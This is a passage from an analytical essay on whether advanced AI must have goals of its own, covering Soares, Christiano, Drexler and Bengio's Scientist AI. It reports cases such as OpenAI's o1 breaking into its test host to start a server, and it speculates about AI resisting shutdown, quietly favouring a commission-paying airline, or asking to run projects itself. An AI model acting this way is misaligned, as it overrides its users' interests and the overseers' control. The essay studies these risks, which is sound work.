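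The theorem requires the assigned goal to affect what the agent does, since no agent could do well at all these goals if it ignored them. So it is fairly safe to claim that an AGI would pursue the goals we give it. But the proof would work equally well for an agent that forgot each goal as soon as it achieved it.

### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis seems to be about the agent's own goals, because it says that almost any final goal could accompany almost any level of intelligence. Armstrong defends a qualified version in *General Purpose Intelligence* because he thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wanted to be much less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and an agent couldn't function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or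 are too complex, and argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any of the others.

One of Armstrong's arguments for the orthogonality thesis begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. AIXI pursues whatever reward signal it is given. Nobody could build AIXI, but we can imagine asking something like it to design a buildable agent with the same goal. Armstrong also points out that a critic of the thesis has to believe there is some goal for which a highly motivated human society couldn't design an efficient algorithm, even with a million years and huge resources.

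These are good arguments that intelligence does little to restrict which goal an agent has. But they don't show that an intelligent system must have a goal, because Armstrong assumes this at the start, writing in a footnote, "We need to assume it has goals, of course." The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that an AGI must have a final goal, just as the fact that a house of any size can be any colour doesn't imply that every house is painted. Armstrong's informal test for a goal is whether an agent achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an AI ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, for example, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals.

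The argument from AIXI suggests what intelligence without a goal might be like. Suppose a system's reward signal never changes. If the system knows this, it has no reason to prefer any action to another, however intelligent it is. Legg and Hutter describe a similar environment where the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does, so it can just as well do nothing. The system would still be able to achieve goals, and it might start doing so as soon as the signal changed. The definition of intelligence therefore doesn't rule out such an AGI, though this doesn't show that anyone will build one.

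### Desires that work beyond the chessboard

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* makes a stronger case that a general system needs goals of its own. It relies on the belief-desire model of action, comparing beliefs to a map and desires to destinations, and argues that improving a system's beliefs doesn't give it desires.

It calls a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a diverse set of situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive, because when the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, its hunger produces a desire to eat the salad. The game-playing program AlphaZero has a much less productive desire, which is to get the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play against it. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

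1. An agent is general to the extent that its desires are productive.
2. The world can correct an agent's beliefs but not its desires. New desires must come from desires the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. Desires that apply only to one domain can't produce desires that apply to others.
4. So a specialised agent can't turn itself into a general one, however intelligent it becomes.

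The first step makes having desires part of being a general agent. But the same paper distinguishes agency from intelligence. A cat is a much more general agent than AlphaZero, though it isn't superintelligent. So unless an AGI has to be a general agent in this sense, the argument doesn't show that it has productive desires. The ability to do a broad range of cognitive work may not require such agency.

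Suppose the booking system can also plan conferences and check expense claims. It acts in many different situations, but perhaps only because each user gives it a new goal. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the system has a standing goal, which is the desire to do what its users ask. This desire can produce many others. Combined with the belief that this traveller wants to go to Lisbon, it produces a desire to find her a flight, much as the rabbit's hunger produces a desire for salad.

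We can test this reply the same way we test the claim that AlphaZero wants to win matches. If the system really wanted to do what people asked, we would expect it to look for requests when it had none, or to resist losing contact with its users. The defender could say that the system wants to do what users ask only *if* they ask. But then the desire would not help us predict anything that we couldn't already predict from knowing that the system has a goal-conditioned policy.

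A productive desire also doesn't have to last. The goal of getting one traveller to Lisbon could lead the system to compare airports, translate a website and write to a bank, yet that goal could disappear once the booking was complete.

### Oaks and beds

The claim that a machine's first desires must come from outside has a precedent in Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make it and use it for that. Fourie (2025) argues in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that advanced AI systems are like beds in that their ends come from the people who design, train and deploy them, however complicated the systems are inside.

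On this view, an AI system is like Aquinas's arrow, and the goals belong to its makers and users. Fourie notes that the ends these people impose at different levels can conflict. A traveller might want the cheapest seat to Lisbon while the company that runs the booking system wants its commission from one airline. If the system favours that airline, it may be serving an end the traveller doesn't know about.

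But the origin of a goal doesn't determine who has it now. Rosa may have learned to value punctuality from her parents, but it is still her goal when she runs for the train. A bed does nothing to fulfil its purpose, whereas the booking system tries again when a payment fails. If it does so because it encodes the destination, it has a represented goal, even though the traveller supplied it. A standing goal wouldn't have to originate in the system either, since developers could instil one in training.

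Fourie himself thinks that imposed ends can lead to the behaviour Bostrom warned about. A system that pursues an imposed end over a long period will need certain things to achieve it, and may well need to keep operating. An AGI could therefore get all of its goals from people and still have a reason to stop them from switching it off.

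## Whether success at long and difficult tasks requires wanting something

A definition of intelligence allows for an AGI that could pursue goals but has none. Nate Soares thinks no such AGI could finish a long and difficult task. His argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* depends on what it takes to complete a large task in an unpredictable world, and very little on what "agent" or "intelligence" means.

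### Returning to the target

Soares wrote in late 2023, when some people were pointing out that large language models had become useful without seeming to want anything. They asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with lots of foreshadowing, and that these were more or less the same fact. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

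1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wanders off towards something else whenever it meets an obstacle won't reliably get where it was going.
3. So a system that reliably succeeds must keep returning to the same target.
4. To bring about the same outcome from many starting points, despite many obstacles, is to want it "in the behaviorist sense".
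5. So a system that reliably succeeds at long tasks wants things in this sense.

Step 4 defines wanting only in terms of behaviour. Soares illustrates it with an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out the oranges inside it, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Wanting in this sense is an attributed goal, but one that must meet a demanding standard. Shah's twitching robot doesn't qualify, because it does nothing to get back to twitching when something stops it. A chess program qualifies to some extent, since it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

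The longer a task is, the more reliably a system must return to its target after meeting an obstacle. Suppose a system returns after 95% of the obstacles it meets. It will get past thirty in a row only 21% of the time. To get past all thirty 75% of the time, it has to return after about 99% of them. So a system that is quite easily distracted could be useful for short jobs but would usually fail at long ones.

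Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the system has to pursue some target, but not necessarily the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans ended up wanting good meals, warmth and the admiration of friends. Pursuing these wants led people to leave descendants reliably enough until they invented birth control. Soares thinks that if AI systems turn out similarly, anyone who tries to shut down a system that is very good at removing obstacles will be another obstacle to it.

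This last step needs more than wanting in the behaviourist sense. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepted the main point in a later review of the post. He wrote that language models don't doggedly pursue long-term goals, which pleases people who worry about AI and disappoints people who want to build an artificial Jeff Bezos. But he denied that catastrophe follows, because an AI could want to finish a long project and also want to act with integrity, as people do, and the second could take priority when the two conflict.

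### Curing Alzheimer's, cancer and ageing

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they again define wanting by behaviour. They mean that the AI will reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. They do not claim that it will have feelings.

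*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page of the supplement, is more careful about which tasks require this. It says an AI could possibly cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist, because a simple drug might be enough. It suggests, with some uncertainty, that curing cancer is more likely to need a system that understands much of human biology deeply and can do things far beyond today's scientists. It argues that curing ageing would surely need a system that is dogged, strategic and goal-oriented.

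*The Road to Wanting* explains persistence by its general usefulness. It compares thermostats with wasps, which can deal with a wider range of problems, and suggests that evolution keeps producing animals that behave as though they want things because this helps them with such problems. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* describes how training can also produce persistence. A language model that has learned only to predict text might end a dirty joke with a swear word. But developers also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well it does at a task, and a model that has learned not to swear will often steer the same joke to a different punchline.

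They also cite a case from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in 2024. o1 had to break into a server and retrieve a piece of text, but the server had failed to start. o1 found a way into the system that was running the test, started the server itself and had it print the text. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the driven behaviour came automatically. The case is a good example of step 3. But the testers had told o1 to get the text, so this is evidence that it persistently pursued an assigned goal, and little evidence about whether it had any goal of its own.

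Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any mind could match humanity's achievements in science and engineering without some tenacity, because tenacious people and institutions produced those achievements. Institutions complicate this argument because they can pursue a goal that many of their members may not share. Some cathedrals took centuries to build, and many of the masons may have wanted little more than their wages. The goal of finishing the building persisted through plans, contracts and a succession of bishops.

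### Where the goal enters

The behaviourist argument leaves open how a system manages to persist. An account from 2025 and 2026 tries to fill this in. It holds that solving an unfamiliar problem takes a loop with three parts, whose names come from reinforcement learning:

- The **actor** proposes a plan.
- The **model** predicts what the plan would lead to. This is a world model.
- The **critic** evaluates the predicted outcome. If it isn't good enough, the actor proposes something else.

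Suppose the booking system has reserved its traveller a seat on a Friday flight to Lisbon, and a strike closes Berlin's airport that morning. The system has no routine for this, so the actor proposes three plans in turn and the model makes these predictions.

| Plan | Chance she is in Lisbon by midnight | Chance she is in Porto that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for an evening flight from Berlin | 0.1 | 0 |
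| Take a train to Hamburg and fly to Lisbon | 0.8 | 0 |
| Take a train to Leipzig, fly to Porto and continue by rail | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the critic gives 1 for being in Lisbon by midnight and 0 for anything else, the plans score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and the system sends her to Hamburg. If the critic instead gives 1 for being in Porto that evening, the scores are 0, 0 and 0.9, and the system sends her to Leipzig. The model's predictions are the same in both cases. The critic specifies the goal and serves as the utility function in the expected utility formula.

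The actor isn't entirely neutral, because with practice it learns to propose the sort of plan the critic tends to rate highly. Eventually it may act well enough without the critic. Rosa's habitual turn towards the office was like this, since nothing was checking where it would take her. Habits work for familiar routes, but the case for the critic is strongest when the problem is new, and long tasks tend to contain new problems.

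A system doesn't always have to search through plans. Someone who wants 10 litres of water a minute at 40 degrees, from a hot tap at 60 degrees and a cold one at 10, can simply solve two equations for the flows $h$ and $c$:

$$h + c = 10, \qquad 60h + 10c = 400.$$

The answer is 6 litres of hot and 4 of cold. There is no loop here, but there is still a target, which enters as the numbers 10 and 400. (The second is the flow multiplied by the temperature.)

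So there is a good case that solving new problems requires a standard for telling good outcomes from bad ones. If the standard is inside the system and causes its choices, it is a represented goal. But the loop works equally well wherever the standard comes from. The booking system's critic could take the standard from each request and discard it when the next customer arrives, or it could always apply one it learned in training.

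A learned critic is also a possible mechanism for Soares's second claim. Most people who have never taken heroin know that it would feel very good, yet don't crave it. Whatever produces their cravings has learned from pleasures they have had, and knowing about another pleasure isn't enough to change it. Similarly, a critic trained to predict reward may learn to assign high value to things that usually accompanied reward, even if the rest of the system can distinguish those things from reward.

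People who use this picture often expect a more capable system to develop preferences about the whole future of the universe, partly because it can foresee more of the effects of its actions. The loop alone gives no reason to expect this. If the critic scores only whether a traveller arrives on Friday, a better model will predict her arrival more accurately. It may also predict the next century, but the critic will score every version of that century the same.

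Today's language models don't usually have a separately trained model and critic, but they can still go through something like the loop in their written reasoning, where they suggest an approach, work out what would happen and try another.

### Asking about Y

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, raised the main objection in the discussion of Soares's post. A system might be very good at answering "Which action would lead to the most X?" without wanting X. We could test this by asking it which action would lead to the most Y. If it answers equally well, it may just be good at predicting the results of actions, with the critic's standard supplied by whoever asks the question.

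Another participant answered with Soares's earlier argument that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to get a complete plan by asking once. A biologist who wanted to know in advance what to do after every possible outcome of twenty experiments, each with three possible results, would need a plan with about 3.5 billion branches. Even in chess, nobody can write down all the moves at the start. So a system that only answers questions will either fail to find a plan, run out of time or memory, recommend running some other reasoner that reacts to events, or need to be shown each result before recommending the next step. Soares thinks that in the last two cases we have to trust something that steers events as they unfold, and that calling it a question-answerer doesn't make it safer.

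But the biologist could ask what to do next after each experiment, which would take twenty questions. One critic of Soares described how developers might train such a system for six-month projects. A person would rate each hour of its work by how much it seemed to help the project. The system might then learn to want a good rating for the hour, or something else, without caring what happens in month six. The critic conceded that this approach could make the system perform much worse, but thought it far from obvious that it would.

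Soares's argument does show that something must preserve the target from one step to the next, and in the biologist's case the repeated question does this.

Christiano also asked which task an AI could not do until it wanted things. He didn't think foreshadowing was a good example, since a writer can decide on the ending first and then plant the hints. He suspected that Soares's answer would be something like going to the moon, and that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster. Someone again offered an earlier example of Soares's, which was to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it realises that naming the right goal directly is too hard and suggests an indirect way of specifying it. Soares himself had said that this tested the relevant ability only tangentially. It seems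 to test originality more than persistence. Curing ageing is a clearer answer to Christiano, though it is the sort of distant example he complained about.

Christiano expected more capable systems to be more likely to want things. He thought a system that gets high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something correlated with it. In his view, the variety of the training matters more than the length of the tasks.

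### The model and the program that runs it

Daniel Kokotajlo defended Soares. He thought language models already want things to some degree when someone prompts them suitably and connects them to a program that lets them act. Christiano replied that we can change what a model wants in this sense by changing its prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk rely on our being unable to control what it wants. He thought it was a sleight of hand to show that a system wants something in the weak sense and then conclude that it will undermine our safety measures.

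Kokotajlo answered that wanting what a prompt tells you to want would be very safe, but would still be wanting. Soares had claimed that competence at long tasks goes with wanting, not that the wants would be hidden or uncontrollable, and Kokotajlo preferred to settle the first point before arguing about the second. His disagreement with Christiano about assigned goals was almost entirely about words. An assigned goal is enough for Soares's steps 1 to 5, but Soares's conclusion about shutdown requires a goal that survives when people try to remove it.

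Alex Turner, another critic, expected AI to manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without any general goal-directedness that holds across situations. He thought most of the apparent agency would come from a surrounding program, often called a scaffold, that prompts the model to plan, criticise its plan, carry it out and summarise the result. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that readers would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If it could, he was 85% confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. A reply pointed out that nearly the whole disagreement was about what "tool-like" means and how to measure it, so even a prizewinning novel would not have settled it without an agreed measure.

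This raises the question of what has the goal. A guided missile clearly has a goal, even if a calculator inside it is just a tool. Suppose the booking system consists of a language model and a short program that repeatedly prompts it with "What should we do next to get her to Lisbon?" The model alone just answers questions, but the combined system is as persistent as anything Soares described, and its repeated emails affect an airline the same way whichever part is responsible.

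Where an agent's goal is located matters to anyone who wants to stop the agent. If the goal is only in the question that the scaffold program sends to the neural network, deleting the question removes the goal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used this to argue that the language agents of 2023 could achieve long-term outcomes without the kind of wanting that leads to danger. People had written the scaffold and understood it, and they could read the agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. The neural network, which nobody understood, didn't have to contain the long-term goal. But he thought developers would lose this reassurance if most of an agent's ability came from extensive reinforcement learning.

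### A week's work

In 2023, Soares could assume that AI was bad at long tasks. The nonprofit METR measures how well AI systems handle longer tasks with a "time horizon". METR times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. GPT-4, a leading model at the time Soares wrote, has a horizon of about four minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Assuming a 40-hour week, that length has grown about 600-fold in three years.

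The exact figure is uncertain because there are few very long tasks to test on, and METR often has to guess how long a task would take people. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in the year, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of one working week could be anywhere from about two working days to more than eleven. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Some of the early growth was also easier than it looks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that tasks that take people 2 minutes are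 almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Two features of the measure matter more for Soares's argument. First, as Kwa explains in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, a time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace, not how long it works on its own. AI systems are usually much faster than people, so a week-long task may take one far less than a week and involve fewer surprises than a week in an office. Second, the standard horizon requires success only half the time, whereas Soares was writing about reliable success. At an 80% success rate, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was only about an hour.

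The tasks also don't include everything Soares had in mind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress has been slower where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't find any of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A defender of Soares could answer Christiano's question by predicting, in advance, that strong wants will appear when AI masters this kind of work.

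Even so, people can now test much of what was speculation in 2023. Systems that finish a week's work must be getting past a good many obstacles, so they want things in the behaviourist sense, at least while they are working. Christiano had already accepted that much about prompted models. His disagreement with Soares is about what happens when something changes:

- **A new target.** Halfway through a long project, someone replaces its aim with a different one. If the old aim was only in the prompt, the system should switch easily and leave nothing of the old aim in its work.
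- **Unrelated tasks.** Someone gives the system hundreds of jobs with nothing in common. Turner's view implies that the results won't lean towards any one outcome. A lean towards one airline would suggest a standing goal.
- **A person in the way.** The system can finish only by getting round somebody who has told it to stop. Soares's argument suggests that it will treat the instruction as an obstacle. If it also wants to act with integrity, as Byrnes thought possible, it may stop.

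Researchers have begun to run experiments like these. Greenblatt's condition makes them more urgent because, as Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. We can no longer assume that an agent's persistence comes mainly from a scaffold that people wrote and understand.

Developers might also be able to test Soares's explanation against Christiano's by training one model on a few kinds of very long task and another on many kinds of short task, then giving both the same unfamiliar jobs. If Soares is right that task length produces wanting, the first model should pursue its targets more persistently. If Christiano is right, the second is more likely to seek reward, even in jobs that take five minutes.

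## Whether highly capable AI can be built without goals of its own

A single working design without goals would refute the claim that high capability requires them. Nobody has built a system without goals that can do everything an AGI could, but there are two detailed proposals. Drexler would divide large projects among AI systems that act only when asked. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio would build a system that only predicts.

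### What selection acts on

Drexler thinks we expect intelligent machines to have their own goals because every earlier intelligence we knew came from biological evolution. He calls this expectation the "creature frame". In *The Resource Frame*, he proposes seeing AI instead as a pool of capabilities that people can shape and direct.

Evolution selects whole organisms. An animal that dies before it reproduces doesn't pass on its genes, so animals' mental abilities evolved because they helped with survival and reproduction. In machine learning, developers select parameters (the numbers inside a network), architectures, training procedures and data by how well the system does its tasks. When a half-trained network performs badly, training adjusts its parameters slightly and continues rather than discarding the network. This process doesn't directly reward a system for continuing to exist.

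Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, in which systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. Such a system works toward assigned goals without needing standing goals of its own. He compares AI to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often at the expense of traits that help in the wild. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because a sheepdog may try to herd children without being asked.

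Drexler accepts that language models can behave as if they had goals, including survival. They learn from text written by people who want to live, seek power and make long-term plans, and can reproduce these patterns when the context calls for them. He thinks such patterns are easier to change than a drive that organises everything an animal does. He also points out that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post, similarly describes goal-oriented behaviour in AI as a property of its training, not evidence of independent agency.

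But a goal that comes from training can still be a standing goal, as Drexler allows. He says reinforcement learning, imitation of people and some architectures can all produce self-preserving behaviour, and he calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on choices developers could make differently. His argument about selection shows only that developers don't directly reward survival. They may still reward persistence at a task, which Soares thinks long tasks require.

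### Planning, choosing, acting and assessing

Drexler proposes organising AI systems the way people already organise large projects, instead of building a single powerful agent. Suppose a city wants a new tram line. Some systems draft alternative plans and others analyse them. Officials choose a plan or ask for changes. Further systems carry out particular tasks, each with a limited budget and authority, and others compare the results with the plan and report back. Drexler doesn't limit how intelligent any of the systems are, and he thinks more intelligence would help in every role.

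No single AI system here needs the goal of completing the tram line. Drafting a plan doesn't commit a system to carrying it out, and the officials supply the goal when they choose a plan.

Drexler argues that the burden of proof is unequal. The claim that dangerous autonomous agency emerges in *all* sufficiently capable AI is universal, so one sufficiently capable architecture without such agency would refute it. The logic is sound, and it applies equally to the claim that every AGI must have goals. But an architecture has to be capable enough to count as a counterexample. Human organisations show that dividing up labour can achieve a great deal when the workers are people with goals of their own. They are weaker evidence that it would work as well with workers that have none.

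Drexler concedes that he hasn't supplied detailed architectures or explained how they would deal with particular failures. He expects his approach to reduce risks but not eliminate them. He also worries that selecting systems for pleasing people could produce ones that give us what we appear to want while damaging our judgment and values. This could happen even if no system had a goal of its own.

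### A forecaster with no stake in the weather

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, with very little ability to act and no goals.

On their definition, a goal-directed agent prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. By contrast, suppose it rains on 30% of days, and developers train a forecaster that has no other information about the weather. They score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it always gives rain a probability of $q$, its average score is

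$$0.3\ln q + 0.7\ln(1-q),$$

which is highest when $q = 0.3$. The best forecast simply matches the data. If the developers count rainy days twice, the best forecast rises to about 0.46. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier with this sort of extra weight does have a preference. It is a preference about forecasts, though, and the forecaster still has no reason to make it rain.

Scientist AI would have two main parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would answer questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight, so a theory with 10 extra bits of hidden instructions would start out 1,024 times less likely. The output is always a probability. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero,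 the organisation Bengio founded, gives an example in which the system might return 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

The training would differ from a language model's in two ways. First, the developers would separate established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what people have said. If someone wrote "I must not be switched off", the data would record that a person wrote this. Second, the system would have to explain why the person wrote it, and would get no reward for writing such things itself.

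The other difference is that the training score would never depend on the effects of the system's predictions. LawZero imagines a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who is rewarded for accurate predictions, so he predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, so the effects of its predictions could not improve its score in that round of training. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next.

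Researchers could use Scientist AI to generate scientific hypotheses and help design safer AI. It could also check other systems' actions by forecasting their consequences, for example when an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, as in *AI Safety* (2026). It could check its own answers in the same way. LawZero describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the program around it withholds the answer.

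When a prediction affects the outcome, even a perfectly accurate system may have more than one correct prediction to choose from. Suppose customers will empty a bank if the system predicts that the bank will fail, but will leave their money there if it predicts that the bank will survive. Either prediction would come true, so accuracy can't determine which one to give. The 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. A later version makes the choice with an explicit rule in the surrounding program, where people can inspect it.

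Training might also produce a predictor with a hidden goal by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that, under certain conditions,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

They group possible predictors by their training scores. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

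Researchers would have to test whether $C$ is small. The 2026 paper also gives only the requirements for an algorithm that separates facts from records of what people say, not the algorithm itself. It makes a good case that prediction doesn't require preferences about the world, but it doesn't yet provide a system that could do the work of an AGI.

### How a prediction becomes a plan

A language model that has learned only to predict text isn't goal-directed by Bengio's definition either. But Bengio and colleagues point out that people can use one in a goal-directed way. Here is how that could work when a strike closes Berlin's airport:

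1. A program gives the model a text about an expert travel agent who is determined to get a client to Lisbon by midnight, and who has just heard about the strike.
2. The model predicts what the travel agent would write next. An expert would probably suggest taking a train to Hamburg and flying from there, so an accurate prediction says the same.
3. The program sends this message to the client, adds her reply to the text, and asks the model to continue.

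If we change "Lisbon" to "Porto" in the first step, the model will probably suggest a different route. To predict an agent well in a new situation, the model has to work out much of what the agent would. So the program and the model together steer the client towards Lisbon, although training never gave the model any preference about where she ends up.

The goal here is assigned, but a prompt can also introduce one that nobody intended. The model may infer that a person like the one in the text would have a certain goal, and then write what that person would write. For example, a story about an assistant who is about to be replaced might lead it to write about resisting. A better model would not necessarily pursue such a goal more effectively. If the text describes a mediocre travel agent, a better model should predict the travel agent's mistakes more accurately, but not plan the client's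 trip any better.

Scientist AI wouldn't imitate people in this way, but it would be easy to build an agent around it. Bengio told Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, that you can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. A program could then choose

$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(\text{goal} \mid a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{harm} \mid a) < \alpha,$$

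where $\alpha$ is the greatest risk of harm that people are willing to accept. If the predictor gives the Hamburg route the best chance of success, 0.8, the program sends the client that way. Bengio is working on a version of this that would keep the predictor's safety guarantees. The 2025 paper had warned that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and then doing it.

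### Chess moves under another name

On the forum LessWrong, one critic of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* said that the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and predictors. A developer could train a network to classify chess moves by quality. The same network is a predictor if we call its outputs "classifications" and a chess player if we call them "moves". The critic added that we can describe even a language model as just predicting text, so that description tells us little. We can describe a great many agents as classifiers, just as we can use a utility function to describe any behaviour as the pursuit of a goal.

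A defender of the approach replied that whether a system becomes a powerful agent depends on how developers train it. A system that learns from a company's share price over several years, while taking many actions a second, will almost certainly become a powerful agent if it becomes competent at all. A system that developers score directly on its answers, regardless of what those answers cause, is much less likely to become one.

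The same defender suggested telling an agent apart from an honest predictor by checking whether its outputs depend on what people will do in response, as an agent's do. Suppose a traveller always does the opposite of what she is told. An agent trying to get her to Lisbon would tell her to stay in Berlin. An honest predictor would still say that the Hamburg route has a 0.8 chance of working if she takes it.

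By this test, the predictor has no goal of getting her to Lisbon. But the program that uses the predictor to rank routes by their chance of success, and then books the best one, does pursue that goal. The whole system can have a goal that the predictor lacks, just as the guided missile can have a goal that the calculator inside it lacks.

A plan can also introduce new goals. *Tools want to become agents* observes that the best plan for achieving something will make good use of the available resources, including the AI itself. So an AI that only gives advice might recommend that its owner let it run the project. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* similarly suggests that a system asked how to cure cancer might describe steps that include building an AI agent. This could happen even if the adviser doesn't want to become an agent, as long as the plan would work.

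### Choosing what to find out

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also objects that the best way to do science is usually to seek out information as an agent would. A system that waits for questions might never run a crucial experiment.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can also help choose experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% of the time if the second is. It would reduce our uncertainty about which theory is true by about 0.53 bits on average. Another experiment, with figures of 60% and 50%, would reduce it by less than 0.01 bits on average. The system can recommend the first experiment without preferring either theory, and people can carry it out.

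Still, some part of the system chooses experiments in order to learn, and learning is a goal. A system that pursued it without restraint might tamper with its instruments to make the results look more informative, so the 2025 paper says designers must guard against this. In the 2026 version, the surrounding program can search databases and run code, but only to improve the answer to the current question. Bengio and colleagues say that training the predictor itself on the results of its interactions with the world would bring back the pressures they want to avoid.

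The objection shows that research needs a goal somewhere, but not that the goal must be in the predictor or last beyond one question.

Someone in the LessWrong discussion suggested a possible drawback to leaving goals out of the predictor. If agency is useful, a system trained to have less of it may need more computing power to reach the same level of ability, and the extra computing power might itself make the system more agentic. They thought it might take experiments to find out whether this increase in agency would outweigh the reduction from training.

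### What people will pay for

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AI systems that only advise people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act on their own. That would give developers a strong reason to build agents even if they don't have to.

Shah doubts that intelligence alone implies goals, but expects people to build goal-directed AI by default. People want AI to help them achieve their goals, and what they want it to do is easy to describe as goals. If an AI is much more intelligent than its user, the user may do best to leave most decisions to it. A system that searches for ways to reach a goal can also find solutions nobody had thought of, as the Go program AlphaGo did with a famous move against a human champion.

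But Shah thinks it matters *why* AI will have goals. If mathematics guaranteed that it would, we could only try to make the goals good. If it will have goals because people choose to build it that way, we can look for other designs that are just as useful. For example, a person could give an AI instructions each morning, and the AI could plan only as far as that evening. Shah doesn't claim that this would be safe, since a powerful system could do a lot of damage in a day. One reader replied that even if we found such a design, other people would still have an incentive to build goal-directed AI, and considered this the more pressing problem.

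The incentive is visible in the AI agents that OpenAI and other companies now sell, which carry out tasks for their users. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. Bengio also told Wiblin that the world is demanding agents with goals.

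These products are good evidence that people will give AI goals, but they aren't evidence that AI needs goals to be capable. Similarly, if most new cars have automatic gearboxes because drivers like them, that doesn't show that a car needs one.

They also don't show that the underlying models have standing goals. An agent that watches air fares for months may do so only because its software keeps repeating the user's instruction to the model. But developers have much more reason to build persistence into an agent that works for months than into one that answers a single question.

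### Which claim a forecast needs

Anyone who assumes that an AGI will have goals simply because it is an AGI relies on the claim that it *must* have them. Scientist AI and Drexler's division of labour both give reason to doubt that claim, though nobody has shown that either can reach the level of an AGI.

A forecast of how AGI will behave can rely on its having goals even if AGI could be built without them. The forecast only requires that people will in practice give AGI goals, or train it in ways that produce them, and that these goals will be of a kind that leads to the predicted behavior. The AI agents already on sale are good evidence that people will assign goals to AI. But a forecast that an AGI will keep resisting shutdown for years needs evidence that it will have goals that last that long.

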